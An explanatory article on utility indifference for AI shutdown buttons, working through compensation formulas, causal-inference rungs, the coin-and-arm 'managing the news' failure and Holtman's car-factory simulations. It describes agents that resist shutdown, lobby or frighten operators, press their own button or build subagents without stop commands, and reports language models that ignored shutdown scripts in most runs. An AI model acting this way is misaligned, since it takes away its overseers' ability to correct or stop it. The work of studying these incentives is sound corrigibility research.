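# Interventional and counterfactual definitions of the compensation in utility indifference

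## The shutdown button, the compensation and three kinds of causal question

Utility indifference is a method for designing an artificial agent that is indifferent to whether its operators switch it off. The agent has a shutdown button, and whenever someone presses it, the agent's score goes up by a compensation, an amount meant to offset what the agent loses from the press. If the amount is right, the agent gains nothing by guarding the button or by pressing it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the idea in 2010, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists it as the first algorithm proposed for keeping such agents open to correction.

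The amount of compensation is hard to set because once someone presses the button, nobody will observe what the agent would have achieved without the press. The amount could be an average over many runs or a figure for this particular run, and these are answers to different kinds of causal question.

### Why the agent has a reason to interfere

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. Their agent maximises expected utility, which means it assigns a number to every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. The operators have written a utility function for normal operation, U_N, as a first attempt at stating what they want. They want a shutdown button because they do not fully trust U_N. A second function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine the two is to score the agent by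 U_S if the button is pressed and by U_N otherwise.

Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if it carries on and 0 if it is shut down, and the chance that the button is pressed is one half. Its expected utility is 5. It could persuade the operators to leave the button alone, which would cut the chance of a press to 0.1 but reduce its utility from carrying on to 9. Its expected utility would then be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it persuades them. It does this because it gets more utility when it keeps working, not because it fears death. Now suppose shutdown gives a utility of 30. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 20, while raising the chance of a press to 0.9, with the same reduction in utility from carrying on, gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.9, so the same agent tries to get itself shut down.

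Soares and colleagues prove that any costly action that makes a button press less likely becomes worthwhile to the agent if the payoff for shutdown is low enough, and that any costly action that makes a press more likely becomes worthwhile if the payoff is high enough. A high payoff can be dangerous too, because an agent that cannot reach its own button could deliberately cause damage to make the operators press the button.

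With the numbers above, neither kind of interference benefits the agent as long as the shutdown payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interference loses the agent 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and if it loses the agent nothing, the payoff must be exactly 10. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the balanced case with a casino. A gambler wins $100 from a red box on heads and $100 from a blue box on tails. The house offers to raise the chance of the red box to 75 per cent if the gambler lets it take $10 out of the blue one. That would lower the expected winnings from $100 to $97.50, so the gambler declines.

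A constant payoff will not keep the agent indifferent for long, though. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has more to lose from a button press than it did before, so the compensation has to change with the agent's prospects.

Researchers dispute how far this describes real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the general argument that almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive. Thorstad argues that an agent may also care about human preferences, and that we can't infer which goal would win without premises about the content and weight of the agent's goals. The experiments that Thorstad reviews have mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would run a shutdown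 script. Three models, all from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4), carried on regardless in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A plain instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, and researchers at Google DeepMind removed the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

None of this changes the arithmetic, which holds for any agent that does maximise expected utility. Thorstad also sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that supports the same point without referring to costs. Thornley's agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Under six assumptions, most of them familiar principles of rational choice, an agent that prefers its prospects without a press will reliably prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause one. The only exception is an agent with no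 preference between the two.

Soares and colleagues state five requirements for the combined utility function:

1. It must give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It must give the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It must give the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring a press about in some other way.
4. It must give the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands as well.
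5. In all other respects the agent should maximise U_N.

The compensation is meant to meet the second and third requirements. Thorstad would drop the third, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage its own shutdown. The fourth is a separate problem because, as Carey and Everitt point out, an indifferent agent may still build subagents that ignore the button. In 2023 they knew of no algorithm that met all the requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a construction for all but the fourth, and an extension aimed at the fourth.

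Soares and colleagues also explain why they would rather remove an agent's motive for misleading its operators than penalise it for doing so. If the motive remains, an agent penalised for "deception" has reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition misses.

### The compensation in symbols

When a single run of the agent reaches the point where someone either presses the button or does not, there are two possible outcomes, the U_N that results without a press and the U_S that results with one. Only one of them occurs. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S plus the compensation if somebody does.

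Let B be 1 if there is a press and 0 if there is none. Write Y_0 for the outcome without a press, Y_1 for the outcome with one, and C for the compensation. The total that the agent maximises in expectation is then

T = (1 − B)Y_0 + B(Y_1 + C).

If Y_0 is 10 and Y_1 is 2, a compensation C of 8 makes T equal to 10 whether or not the button is pressed. In practice the designer doesn't have both values and has to calculate C. The calculation may use the history h, which is everything that has happened up to the button event. Soares and colleagues based their calculation on averages over runs with a press and runs without one.

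The same structure appears wherever an agent's reward depends on an event that the agent can influence. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert venue and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear them. If the robot maximises the sum of its rewards, it gives everyone a wristband. The designer wants the later reward to depend on the wristband without giving the robot a motive to manipulate who gets one. Armstrong and O'Rourke find indifference methods attractive because they need only simple operations on the reward, and so could work even where the reward is too complicated for people to understand.

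### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining. A harvesting robot with a shutdown button illustrates the difference. Hail falls on half of all afternoons. The operator reads the forecast at noon and usually presses the button when hail is coming. The robot has no access to the forecast. If it keeps working, its utility U_N is 10 on a clear afternoon and 2 under hail. If it is parked, its utility U_S is 1 in any weather.

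| Out of 100 days | Hail | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses | 45 | 5 |
| Operator does not press | 5 | 45 |
| Y_0, the harvest without a press | 2 | 10 |
| Y_1, the value of parking | 1 | 1 |

*Rung one* questions ask which things occur together, such as how much the robot earned on days with a press and on days without one. It earned 1 on each day with a press and averaged (5 × 2 + 45 × 10)/50 = 9.2 on the 50 days without one.

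*Rung two* concerns the effect of setting a variable, such as what happens if someone presses the button, or doesn't, regardless of the forecast. Pearl writes these interventions as do(B = 1) and do(B = 0). Under do(B = 0), the robot works in both hail and sunshine and averages 6.

A *rung three* question is about one particular case. The operator pressed the button today, and it hailed at three o'clock. The question is what today would have yielded without the press, and the answer is 2.

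"What the robot would have earned without a press" has at least three values, 9.2, 6 and 2, each the correct answer to a different question. The first two differ because the conditions that lead the operator to press the button also lead to a poor harvest. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which such a difference reverses the conclusion about whether a drug improves survival. Of the patients who took the drug, 74 per cent survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. But if everyone took it, 25 per cent would survive, and if no one did, 40 per cent would. The drug helped patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harmed the rest, and physicians had mostly prescribed it to the resistant patients.

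A single structural causal model covers all three rungs. It consists of the variables of interest, a set of background variables (the noise, u), a probability distribution over the noise, and, for each variable of interest, a function called a causal mechanism that computes its value from the noise and other variables. Chance enters only through u, so the values of u and any outside inputs determine everything else. In the harvest model, u records whether hail comes and whether the operator misjudges the day. One mechanism computes B from u, and another computes the outcome from B and u. An intervention on B replaces its mechanism with a constant.

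Each rung is then a different calculation on the same model. The rung-one calculation leaves every mechanism unchanged and averages over the values of u that lead to no press. The rung-two calculation replaces the mechanism for B with the constant 0 and averages over all values of u, or over those compatible with h. The rung-three calculation has three steps, which *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) lists under Pearl's names: abduction (inferring u from what happened in this run), action (replacing the mechanism for B) and prediction (computing the outcome with the inferred u). Abduction is easy here because the hail is visible.

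Carey and Everitt express the shutdown problem as a model of this type. The human's request is a variable with its own mechanism, whose inputs can include the agent's earlier decisions. The agent can use this influence to manipulate the request, and setting the button by intervention removes the influence.

The average compensation among pressed cases, E[Y_0 − Y_1 | B = 1], is hard to place on the ladder. On the 50 days when the operator pressed the button, the robot would have averaged (45 × 2 + 5 × 10)/50 = 2.8 without the press. Subtracting the 1 it earned by parking gives an average of 1.8. Statisticians call the negative of this quantity the effect of treatment on the treated. It can be placed on rung three in Pearl's notation, since it combines an actual press with an outcome without one. Wu and Wang place it on rung two because it requires only the separate distributions of Y_0 and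 Y_1 within the pressed group. They regard the difference as one of convention.

### Two coins

The button has no effect on whether it hails, so it was obvious how to carry the chance events of the actual afternoon over to the imagined one, but usually this is less clear. Suppose the outcome is Y_0 without a press and Y_1 with one, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Experiments can establish these probabilities, but not the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1.

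| How the coins go together | Both 1 | Both 0 | Only Y_0 is 1 | Only Y_1 is 1 | Y_0, in a run where Y_1 is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin decides both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 for certain |
| Two separate coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| One coin, read in reverse | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 for certain |

Each row is a coupling of the same two distributions. Roch's *Modern Discrete Probability* (2014) defines a coupling as a joint distribution with specified marginals, which are the distributions of each variable taken alone. A coupling of two fair coins has only one free number, the probability t that both come up 1. Both then come up 0 with probability t as well, and each mixed result has probability 1/2 − t, so t can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

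Bareinboim and colleagues use the first and last rows to build two structural causal models of a patient who took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, the patient would have died in one model and lived in the other, yet both models predict the same results for every observation and experiment. Wu and Wang give a less symmetrical example with two groups of patients, in each of which 40 per cent would survive untreated and 60 per cent treated. The treatment saves 20 per cent of the first group and harms nobody, while in the second group it saves 50 per cent and kills 30 per cent. They use this to distinguish rung two from rung three. A quantity belongs to rung two if it depends only on each branch's own distribution, and to rung three if it needs the joint distribution.

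*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) shows that anyone who writes down a causal mechanism also chooses a coupling, perhaps without noticing. If the mechanism is run twice on the same noise, once for each setting of the input, the coupling is the joint distribution of the resulting pairs of outcomes. Another mechanism may give the same outcome probabilities for each setting and still pair the outcomes differently.

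The compensation C can therefore use quantities from any of the three rungs. It can contain averages over observed runs with and without a press, or averages over what would follow, given h, if someone set the button one way or the other. It can also be the exact difference Y_0(u) − Y_1(u) for the noise of the actual run, which requires choosing a coupling first. The agent is indifferent here if any two courses of action with the same expected Y_0 also have the same expected T, however they affect the probability of a press or the circumstances in which it comes. Which of the three kinds of quantity must C contain for the agent to be indifferent?

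## Compensation from observed presses, and why an intervention alone does not repair it

Soares and colleagues calculated their compensation from observational (rung-one) averages. This removes the agent's reason to make a press more or less likely, but gives it a reason to choose the circumstances in which a press happens.

### The formula and its proof

Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. It then makes an observation, which includes whether someone has pressed the button, and after that it takes a final action. The compensation, which they call f, is

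f(a1) = E[U_N | B = 0; a1] − E[U_S | B = 1; a1].

The vertical bar stands for conditioning, so the first average covers only the runs without a press and the second only the runs with one. The semicolon means that both averages use the probabilities that hold if the agent takes action a1. The first term is a bonus equal to what the agent expects from a run without a press, which removes the motive to prevent a press. The second is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to earn by shutting down, which removes the motive to cause a press.

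Because f depends only on the first action, it adds the same number to every option that remains after a press and can't change their ranking. After a press, the agent therefore does whatever U_S ranks highest, and the designer can work out f from that. So the definition isn't circular, even though f depends on what the agent does after a press, and that depends on a total utility that includes f. It also follows that an agent that sees a press will shut down, which satisfies the first of the five requirements.

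The proof about behaviour before the press takes two lines. In runs without a press the agent receives U_N, which averages E[U_N | B = 0; a1]. In runs with a press it receives U_S + f(a1), which averages

E[U_S | B = 1; a1] + E[U_N | B = 0; a1] − E[U_S | B = 1; a1] = E[U_N | B = 0; a1].

The two averages are equal, so the probability of a press drops out and the expected total is

E[T; a1] = E[U_N | B = 0; a1].

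The agent that would have given up 1 unit of utility to persuade its operators not to press the button now expects 9 units if it persuades them and 10 if it doesn't, whatever the chance of a press, so it doesn't try to. It would make the same choice if persuading them lowered its utility by only a thousandth of a unit.

Soares and colleagues also state the result as a claim about behaviour. Before the button event, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes the button will not be pressed. The agent need not hold that belief itself, and it will make the same choices even if it knows that a press is 90 per cent likely.

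This compensation can reward an agent for leaving a stop command out of the subagents it builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that the programming time needed to include a stop command lowers U_N by 1 unit, and that leaving it out lowers U_S by 50 units if a press comes and the machines keep running. The agent leaves it out. In a run with a press, U_S falls by 50, but the penalty term also shrinks by 50 and the bonus grows by 1, so the agent gains 1 unit overall. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which compensates the agent for any damage it does to its own performance after a press.

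Carey and Everitt get a positive result from the same maximisation, but it requires two strong assumptions. Every first policy that maximises expected U_N given no shutdown request must leave the human vigilant, and the agent must remain able to obey a later request whatever it did at first. The second assumption fails if the agent has built unstoppable machinery. The first excludes much of what could go wrong with the human, and the formula does not guarantee that it holds.

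### The coin and the arm

An agent with no incentive to change the probability of a press may still have an incentive to change the circumstances in which it happens. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and U_S is 0 for both. The agent can either watch the coin or build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, nobody presses the button and the expected total is 5. If it builds the arm, every run without a press has heads. The average of U_N over those runs is 10 and the penalty term is 0, so the compensation is 10.

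| | Total on heads | Total on tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 0 + 10 | 10 |

The coin is still fair and the expected Y_0 is 5 in both rows, but the expected totals differ by 5, so the agent is not indifferent. This doesn't contradict the proof, which shows that the agent's expected total equals its average over runs without a press. The arm raises that average by removing the bad runs from it.

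Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it against evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Once the agent has built the arm, the absence of a press would be excellent news about the coin, and the formula credits the agent with the value of that news even when the press comes.

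The gain grows as the good outcome becomes less likely. Suppose the agent can choose between a guaranteed 8 and a gamble that yields 10 once in a thousand tries and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.01. But if the agent also builds a device that presses the button whenever the gamble fails, its expected total is 10, and it takes the gamble. Arbital compares a button used this way to an "outcome pump". In its example, an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if it hits. The asteroid then misses in every future without a press. Arbital is criticizing a rule that gives fixed weights to futures with and without a press, but the fault comes from the conditional average, which the 2015 formula also uses.

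The agent can also gain by removing an arm. If an arm already exists that presses the button on *heads*, every run without a press has tails, and the agent's expected total is 0. Removing the arm raises that total to 5. This seems the more worrying case, because the operators don't trust U_N. They may well want to stop the agent when it achieves something that U_N rates very highly, which would give the agent a reason to change that tendency in them.

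The agent does not need access to the button either, since it could do damage after every setback until the operators press it. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same failure as an incentive to terrify the user whenever something goes wrong. It reports that several proposals turned out to have this flaw in a less obvious form, and that workshops on the problem produced no really good ideas.

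### Intervening before the coin lands

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning, in place of conditional reasoning, might cure the problem, and left the details to future work. The obvious way to try it is to replace each condition with an intervention:

C(a1) = E[U_N | do(B = 0); a1] − E[U_S | do(B = 1); a1].

When the link between the arm and the button is cut, the absence of a press carries no information about the coin, so the average of U_N returns to 5. Since U_S is 0, the compensation is 5.

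An agent that builds the arm now receives 10 on heads and 0 + 5 on tails, which averages 7.5. Watching is still worth 5. The intervention has cut the gain from the arm from 5 to 2.5, so the agent will still build the arm if doing so takes less than 2.5 from its total. With the arm that presses on heads, the agent's expected total is 2.5 instead of 5, so it would give up almost 2.5 to get rid of that arm.

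The compensation of 5 is a correct average over all tosses. The trouble is that the agent receives it only on tails, where carrying on would have yielded nothing, while on heads it keeps the full 10. As long as U_S is 0, the expected total is

E[T] = E[Y_0] + P(B = 1) × (E[Y_0] − E[Y_0 | B = 1]).

The agent's expected total is E[Y_0], minus what the runs with a press would have contributed, P(B = 1) × E[Y_0 | B = 1], plus the compensation the agent collects in those runs, P(B = 1) × E[Y_0]. For the arm, this gives 5 + 0.5 × (5 − 0) = 7.5. The agent gains whenever the runs with a press would have gone worse than average. If a second, unrelated coin decided the press, the difference in brackets would be zero and the agent would gain nothing, but the conditional formula would also have worked in that case.

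"Halved" applies only to a fair coin. If heads has probability q, watching is worth 10q. The arm is worth 10 under the conditional formula and 10q(2 − q) under the intervention.

| Chance of heads | Watching | Arm, conditioning | Arm, intervening | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.199 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9.9 | 90% |

So the intervention deals with the wildest gambles. Under conditioning, a one-in-a-hundred chance becomes as good as a certainty, whereas under the intervention the arm is always worth less than twice as much as watching. But the intervention does little about everyday setbacks in a plan that usually succeeds, which an agent would probably meet most often.

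In the repair above, the intervention applies only to C. The real button, which is connected to the arm, still determines whether the agent receives Y_0 or the compensation. *A shutdown problem proposal*, a later forum post, gives a common diagnosis in its comments, that outcome pumps are a fault of evidential decision theory and do() avoids them. That is right for the design discussed there, but that design has no compensation term and evaluates the agent's prospects entirely under interventions.

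### The forum proposal

A version of this repair appeared in 2014, in the comments on Nate Soares's (So8res) forum post *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*. The commenters were working from an early copy of the paper and began with something different. One of them, Karl, proposed that after a press the agent should receive the best U_N it could still have achieved given what it had *actually observed*, minus the best U_S. In the coin example, the agent's observations include the coin. On tails, the best achievable U_N is 0, so the compensation is 0 and the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

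Another commenter, lackofcheese, wanted the agent to care about its future ability to shut down as well. A first attempt failed. As Karl pointed out, it amounted to maximising the sum of E[U_N | B = 0] and E[U_S | B = 1], which gives the agent two sets of news to manage: it would want a press after news that is bad under U_N, and no press after news that is bad under U_S. The next version added to each branch the best value that the other utility function could have reached after the same observation. So8res then offered a tidier form:

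- without a press, the agent receives U_N + E[U_S | do(B = 1)];
- with a press, it receives U_S + E[U_N | do(B = 0)].

This formula has no minus sign, which helps with the building machinery. Leaving out the stop command gains 1 unit of U_N and loses 50 units of U_S in either branch, for a net loss of 49, so the agent includes the command. So8res thought the method seemed to meet all the requirements but warned that it probably had undiscovered undesirable properties. lackofcheese worried that an agent that believed it had to take over the world to save it might see so much U_N at stake that the shutdown term would matter little.

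How the formula treats the coin depends on what the expectation takes as known. When Armstrong asked how to interpret the do(), So8res answered that the calculation uses the agent's model of the world "as it was before making the observation". On that reading, the coin's outcome is still unknown. With U_S at 0, the agent with the arm receives 10 on heads and 5 on tails, for an average of 7.5, as before. The tidier formula thus brought back an incentive that Karl's version had removed, apparently because it used an expectation instead of a value for the observation actually made.

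Armstrong raised another objection in the same thread. Suppose a press is certain, and someone offers the agent 2 units of U_N if there is no press, in exchange for 1 unit now. Accepting loses 1 unit, since the 2 units will never arrive. But the agent's total after the press includes E[U_N | do(B = 0)], which is −1 + 2 = 1 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses, so it accepts. So8res conceded the point. Separating the button's signal from the physical act of pressing would help if the deal depended on the physical act, because the intervention would override the signal and leave the act in place. The agent would still accept a deal that depended on the signal.

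This second objection differs in kind from the one about the arm. Accepting the deal raises Y_0, and an indifferent agent ranks its actions by Y_0, so its indifference leads it to take bad bets against its own shutdown. Building the arm does not change the expected Y_0, and an agent that builds it is not indifferent.

### How much of the history the calculation uses

The compensation depends on whether the expectation conditions on the button or intervenes on it, and on how much of the history h it takes as given. These two choices are easy to confuse in the coin example because the coin and the button arrive in a single observation, and f cannot use either because it depends only on the first action. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent with many steps would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, and So8res sketched the same extension with do(). If the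 coin lands one step before the button event, the extended calculation can take the result as given. The compensation on tails, calculated at the moment of the press, is then 0, and the agent gains nothing from the arm.

The original proposal, Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), already used the full history without any intervention. It sorts possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to a chosen event, and computes the compensation by conditioning within each group. Suppose the arm is slightly unreliable and, when the coin lands tails, fails to press one time in a hundred. In the tails worlds without a press, U_N is 0, so the compensation on tails is 0 and the arm is worth 5. Under the 2015 formula, which pools heads and tails, the same arm is worth about 9.9.

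With a perfect arm, no world has tails and no press, so Armstrong's average over such worlds is zero divided by zero. Armstrong foresaw this kind of failure and recommended that the event be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant whatever the agent learns. He also proved that pooling different histories does no harm if the event is independent of everything before it. A shutdown button is rarely like that, since operators press it because of what has already happened. An intervention avoids the division by zero, though it was first suggested for a different reason. E[U_N | tails, do(B = 0)] is 0 even if the arm never fails, because the expected value of U_N when the button is held up after tails is defined whether or not that ever happens.

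## The exact condition for indifference, and when values at the moment of the press meet it

The coin example gave three values for the arm, 10, 7.5 and 5, depending on how the designer calculated the compensation. One equation accounts for all three by comparing the agent with a benchmark agent that values each policy a (a plan of action for the whole run) at E[Y_0 | a], as if someone held the button unpressed throughout. An agent that matches this benchmark is indifferent in the sense defined earlier, because any two policies with the same expected Y_0 then have the same expected total.

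### The overpayment for a press

Multiplying out the definition of the total gives

T = (1 − B)Y_0 + B(Y_1 + C)

= Y_0 − BY_0 + BY_1 + BC

= Y_0 + B(C − (Y_0 − Y_1)).

This is true in every run, so it is also true of the averages under policy a:

E[T | a] = E[Y_0 | a] + E[B(C − (Y_0 − Y_1)) | a].

A press costs the agent Y_0 − Y_1, so C − (Y_0 − Y_1) is the amount by which the compensation exceeds the cost, or the overpayment. Since B is 0 in runs without a press, the last term is the chance of a press times the average overpayment when one happens:

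P(B = 1 | a) × (E[C | B = 1, a] − E[Y_0 − Y_1 | B = 1, a]).

The agent meets the benchmark exactly when this extra term is zero for every policy. This requires C to have the same average as Y_0 − Y_1 over the pressed cases, though it can be too high in one run and too low in another. For the harvesting robot, the right average was 1.8. Adding the same non-zero amount to every policy's total would also leave the agent's ranking unchanged, but this can't happen if some policy rules out a press, because the extra term is zero for that policy.

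The arm presses the button only on tails, when the agent loses nothing from a press. In those runs, which are half of the total, the 2015 formula still gives the agent 10, and the intervention before the toss gives it 5. Averaged over all runs, this excess compensation adds 5 and 2.5 to the benchmark of 5. With the arm that presses on heads, the compensation is too small, because the agent loses 10 from a press and the two formulas give it only 0 and 5.

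The equation also shows that the mistake in the 2015 formula is in the bonus term, which is wrongly averaged over runs without a press. The penalty term, E[U_S | B = 1; a1], is correctly averaged over runs with a press, so replacing both conditions with interventions also changed a term that was already correct.

### Calculating from the history

Suppose the calculation waits until the button event and takes the whole history up to that point as given:

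C(h) = E[Y_0 | h, do(B = 0)] − E[Y_1 | h, do(B = 1)].

This meets the condition if, given h, the press is independent of the remaining noise (the chance factors that can still affect Y_0 or Y_1 once h is fixed). The proof uses all the runs that share a history h.

1. Because of the independence, the runs with a press have the same mix of remaining noise as the whole group. So E[Y_0 − Y_1 | h, B = 1] = E[Y_0 − Y_1 | h].
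2. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so this equals E[Y_0 | h] − E[Y_1 | h].
3. Y_0 is what happens if the button stays unpressed and Y_1 is what happens if someone presses it, so these two averages are the ones that do(B = 0) and do(B = 1) give. Their difference is C(h).

The average excess compensation is therefore zero within each history. It stays zero however the policy changes the probabilities of the histories, so the agent can't gain by making some histories more likely.

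Rung two is enough because each average in step 2 uses only one branch's own distribution, so the designer never has to specify the joint distribution of the two branches' outcomes. With the two coins from the earlier table, C is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 in all three rows. If one coin decides both outcomes but is read in reverse for one branch, the exact difference is 1 in half the runs and −1 in the other half, which still averages to 0.

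For the arm, h includes the coin, so the compensation on tails is 0 and the expected total falls to 5, the same as for watching. The arm makes the press depend entirely on the coin, but this does no harm because once h is fixed, the press is either certain or impossible, and therefore independent of everything else. Operators can react as strongly as they like to what the agent has done, as long as whatever influences them is either in h or unrelated to the outcomes. The harvest operator's forecast meets neither condition.

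### Armstrong's groups of worlds

Armstrong's 2010 method compares worlds with the same history, as C(h) does, but it conditions on the event, whereas C(h) intervenes. It adds E[U_N | h, B = 0] − E[U_S | h, B = 1] to the agent's utility in worlds where the event happens. (The paper has a single utility function, so the utility of worlds with the event takes the place of U_S.) Among worlds with the same history, those with the event and those without it then have the same average total utility. Armstrong concludes that the agent does not care how probable the event is. Nothing the agent learns before the event can separate two worlds with the same history, so new information either keeps all the worlds that share a history or rules them all out.

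Making the two halves' averages equal is not enough to meet the benchmark, since the 2015 formula did that and still missed it. Both halves of Armstrong's group have the average E[Y_0 | h, B = 0], whereas the benchmark is E[Y_0 | h]. The two are equal if the worlds without the event are a fair sample of the group. The quantum measurement that Armstrong recommended ensures this, because its result doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Conditioning on the result then gives the same number as setting it from outside, so a rung-one calculation gives the rung-two answer.

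The same equation explains why Armstrong could merge groups. Suppose a measurement triggers the button with probability 0.2 whether the coin has landed heads or tails. Pooling the two histories gives a compensation of 5. A press after heads loses the agent 10, so it receives 5 too little, and a press after tails loses it nothing, so it receives 5 too much. These errors cancel because the two kinds of press are equally common, so a compensation of 5 is exactly right for the measurement. With the arm, every press comes after tails, so the same compensation is always 5 too much.

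Armstrong saw two practical uses for this. An agent that can't yet tell certain histories apart can begin with coarse groups and refine them later without invalidating its earlier calculations. People who have only a rough version of the agent's utility function can still check that the two halves balance, using groups as fine as they can distinguish.

The 2010 paper opens with a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns on humanity, but in the actual proposal a measurement sets off the explosives. If the person decided instead, independence would be an assumption rather than a fact of physics.

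### A difference between two values

An example posted online in 2025 has Bob travelling across London to Tower Bridge, where he will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. He carries a radio receiver. If someone presses a button on the matching transmitter, his destination becomes St Paul's Cathedral, and the device adjusts his pay by the difference in expected travel time to the two places from his current position. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, he gets an extra £10. At 10 p.m., he would therefore earn £100 by going to the bridge or £90 + £10 by going to the cathedral. Changing traffic is not a problem if the device uses the conditions at the moment of the press.

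Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of compensation a corrective reward. In their version, the agent switches from one reward function to another at a fixed time. It then receives the maximum reward it could still have expected under the old function, minus the reward it now expects to get under the new one by following its own policy. Both amounts are expected values of following a policy from the present history, so this is a rung-two calculation. Before the switch, the agent behaves like an optimal maximiser of U_N. Afterwards it maximises U_S, because its actions can no longer change the compensation.

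The correction also works when the agent's behaviour changes but its reward doesn't. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong applied it to two standard learning algorithms in 2016. Sarsa estimates the value of an action partly from the next action the agent takes, so forcing that next action distorts the estimate. Suppose the agent would have chosen an action worth 10 but has to take one worth 4. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9 for later rewards, the correction is 0.1 × 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 0.54. Q-learning needs no correction because it uses the value of the best available next action, whether or not the agent takes it.

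### The car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested a corrective reward in simulations where a button press can come at any step. The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars in each. A petrol car earns 2 before the press and loses 2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, the public presses the "stop petrol" button at the end of step 6. The agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the lobbying power, which is the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the press.

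Without compensation, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power, and at a power of 2 or more the press never happened. Holtman then changed the reward for electric cars after the press. When that reward was 1.5, the agent still lobbied for delay. At 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, and at exactly 2 it did not lobby. But the designers would have to find that value before starting the agent. If people chose it at the time of the press, the agent could lobby to influence their choice.

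With the corrective reward, the simulation calculates the compensation at the moment of the press, when nineteen steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, petrol production would be worth 20 × (1 − 0.9^19)/0.1, or about 173, and electric production half of that, so the compensation is about 86. Holtman ran this agent with lobbying powers from 0.2 to 5. It never lobbied, and it switched to electric cars as soon as the button was pressed.

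Holtman's proof works backwards from the press. When the press comes, the value of continuing under U_S plus the compensation equals the value of continuing under U_N. One step earlier, the press and no-press outcomes therefore both have the value that a pure U_N-maximiser would give them, so the agent makes the same choice as that maximiser. The same argument applies to every earlier step. The proof assumes that the agent can keep its reward function intact.

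Holtman also simulated the coin and the arm. In step 3 the agent can gamble that step's production, making twenty cars if it wins and none if it loses. The gamble comes with a free arm that presses the button on a loss.

| Chance of winning | No compensation | 2015 formula | Value at the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | declines | gambles | declines |
| 0.4 | declines | gambles | declines |
| 0.5 | declines | gambles | either |
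| 0.6 | declines | gambles | gambles |
| 0.7 | gambles | gambles | gambles |

A one-half chance of twenty cars is worth the same as ten cars for certain, so the last column matches the benchmark's prediction. The agent considers only the odds, not the arm. Holtman still counts the choices at 0.5 and above as a failure of the third requirement, because the agent takes an action that may press its own button. If the same gamble were available without the arm and building the arm used resources, the agent would not build it.

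### Errors of timing

Soares and colleagues' formula calculates the compensation from the action one step before the button event, and Holtman found that this causes trouble even without an arm. The agent often foresees the press with certainty, and the average over runs without a press is then zero divided by zero, as Armstrong had warned. Holtman had the simulator count such values as zero, and the agent lobbied for delay.

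Dropping both conditions removed the division but kept the early starting point. The calculation then replays the agent's last action under each utility function. If that action was lobbying, its nine petrol cars count as +18 under U_N and −18 under U_S, and the subtraction gives the agent an unearned bonus of 36. Later rewards count for less, so the agent wants the bonus early. It lobbied for an earlier press at lobbying powers of 1 and above, but not at 0.5 or below.

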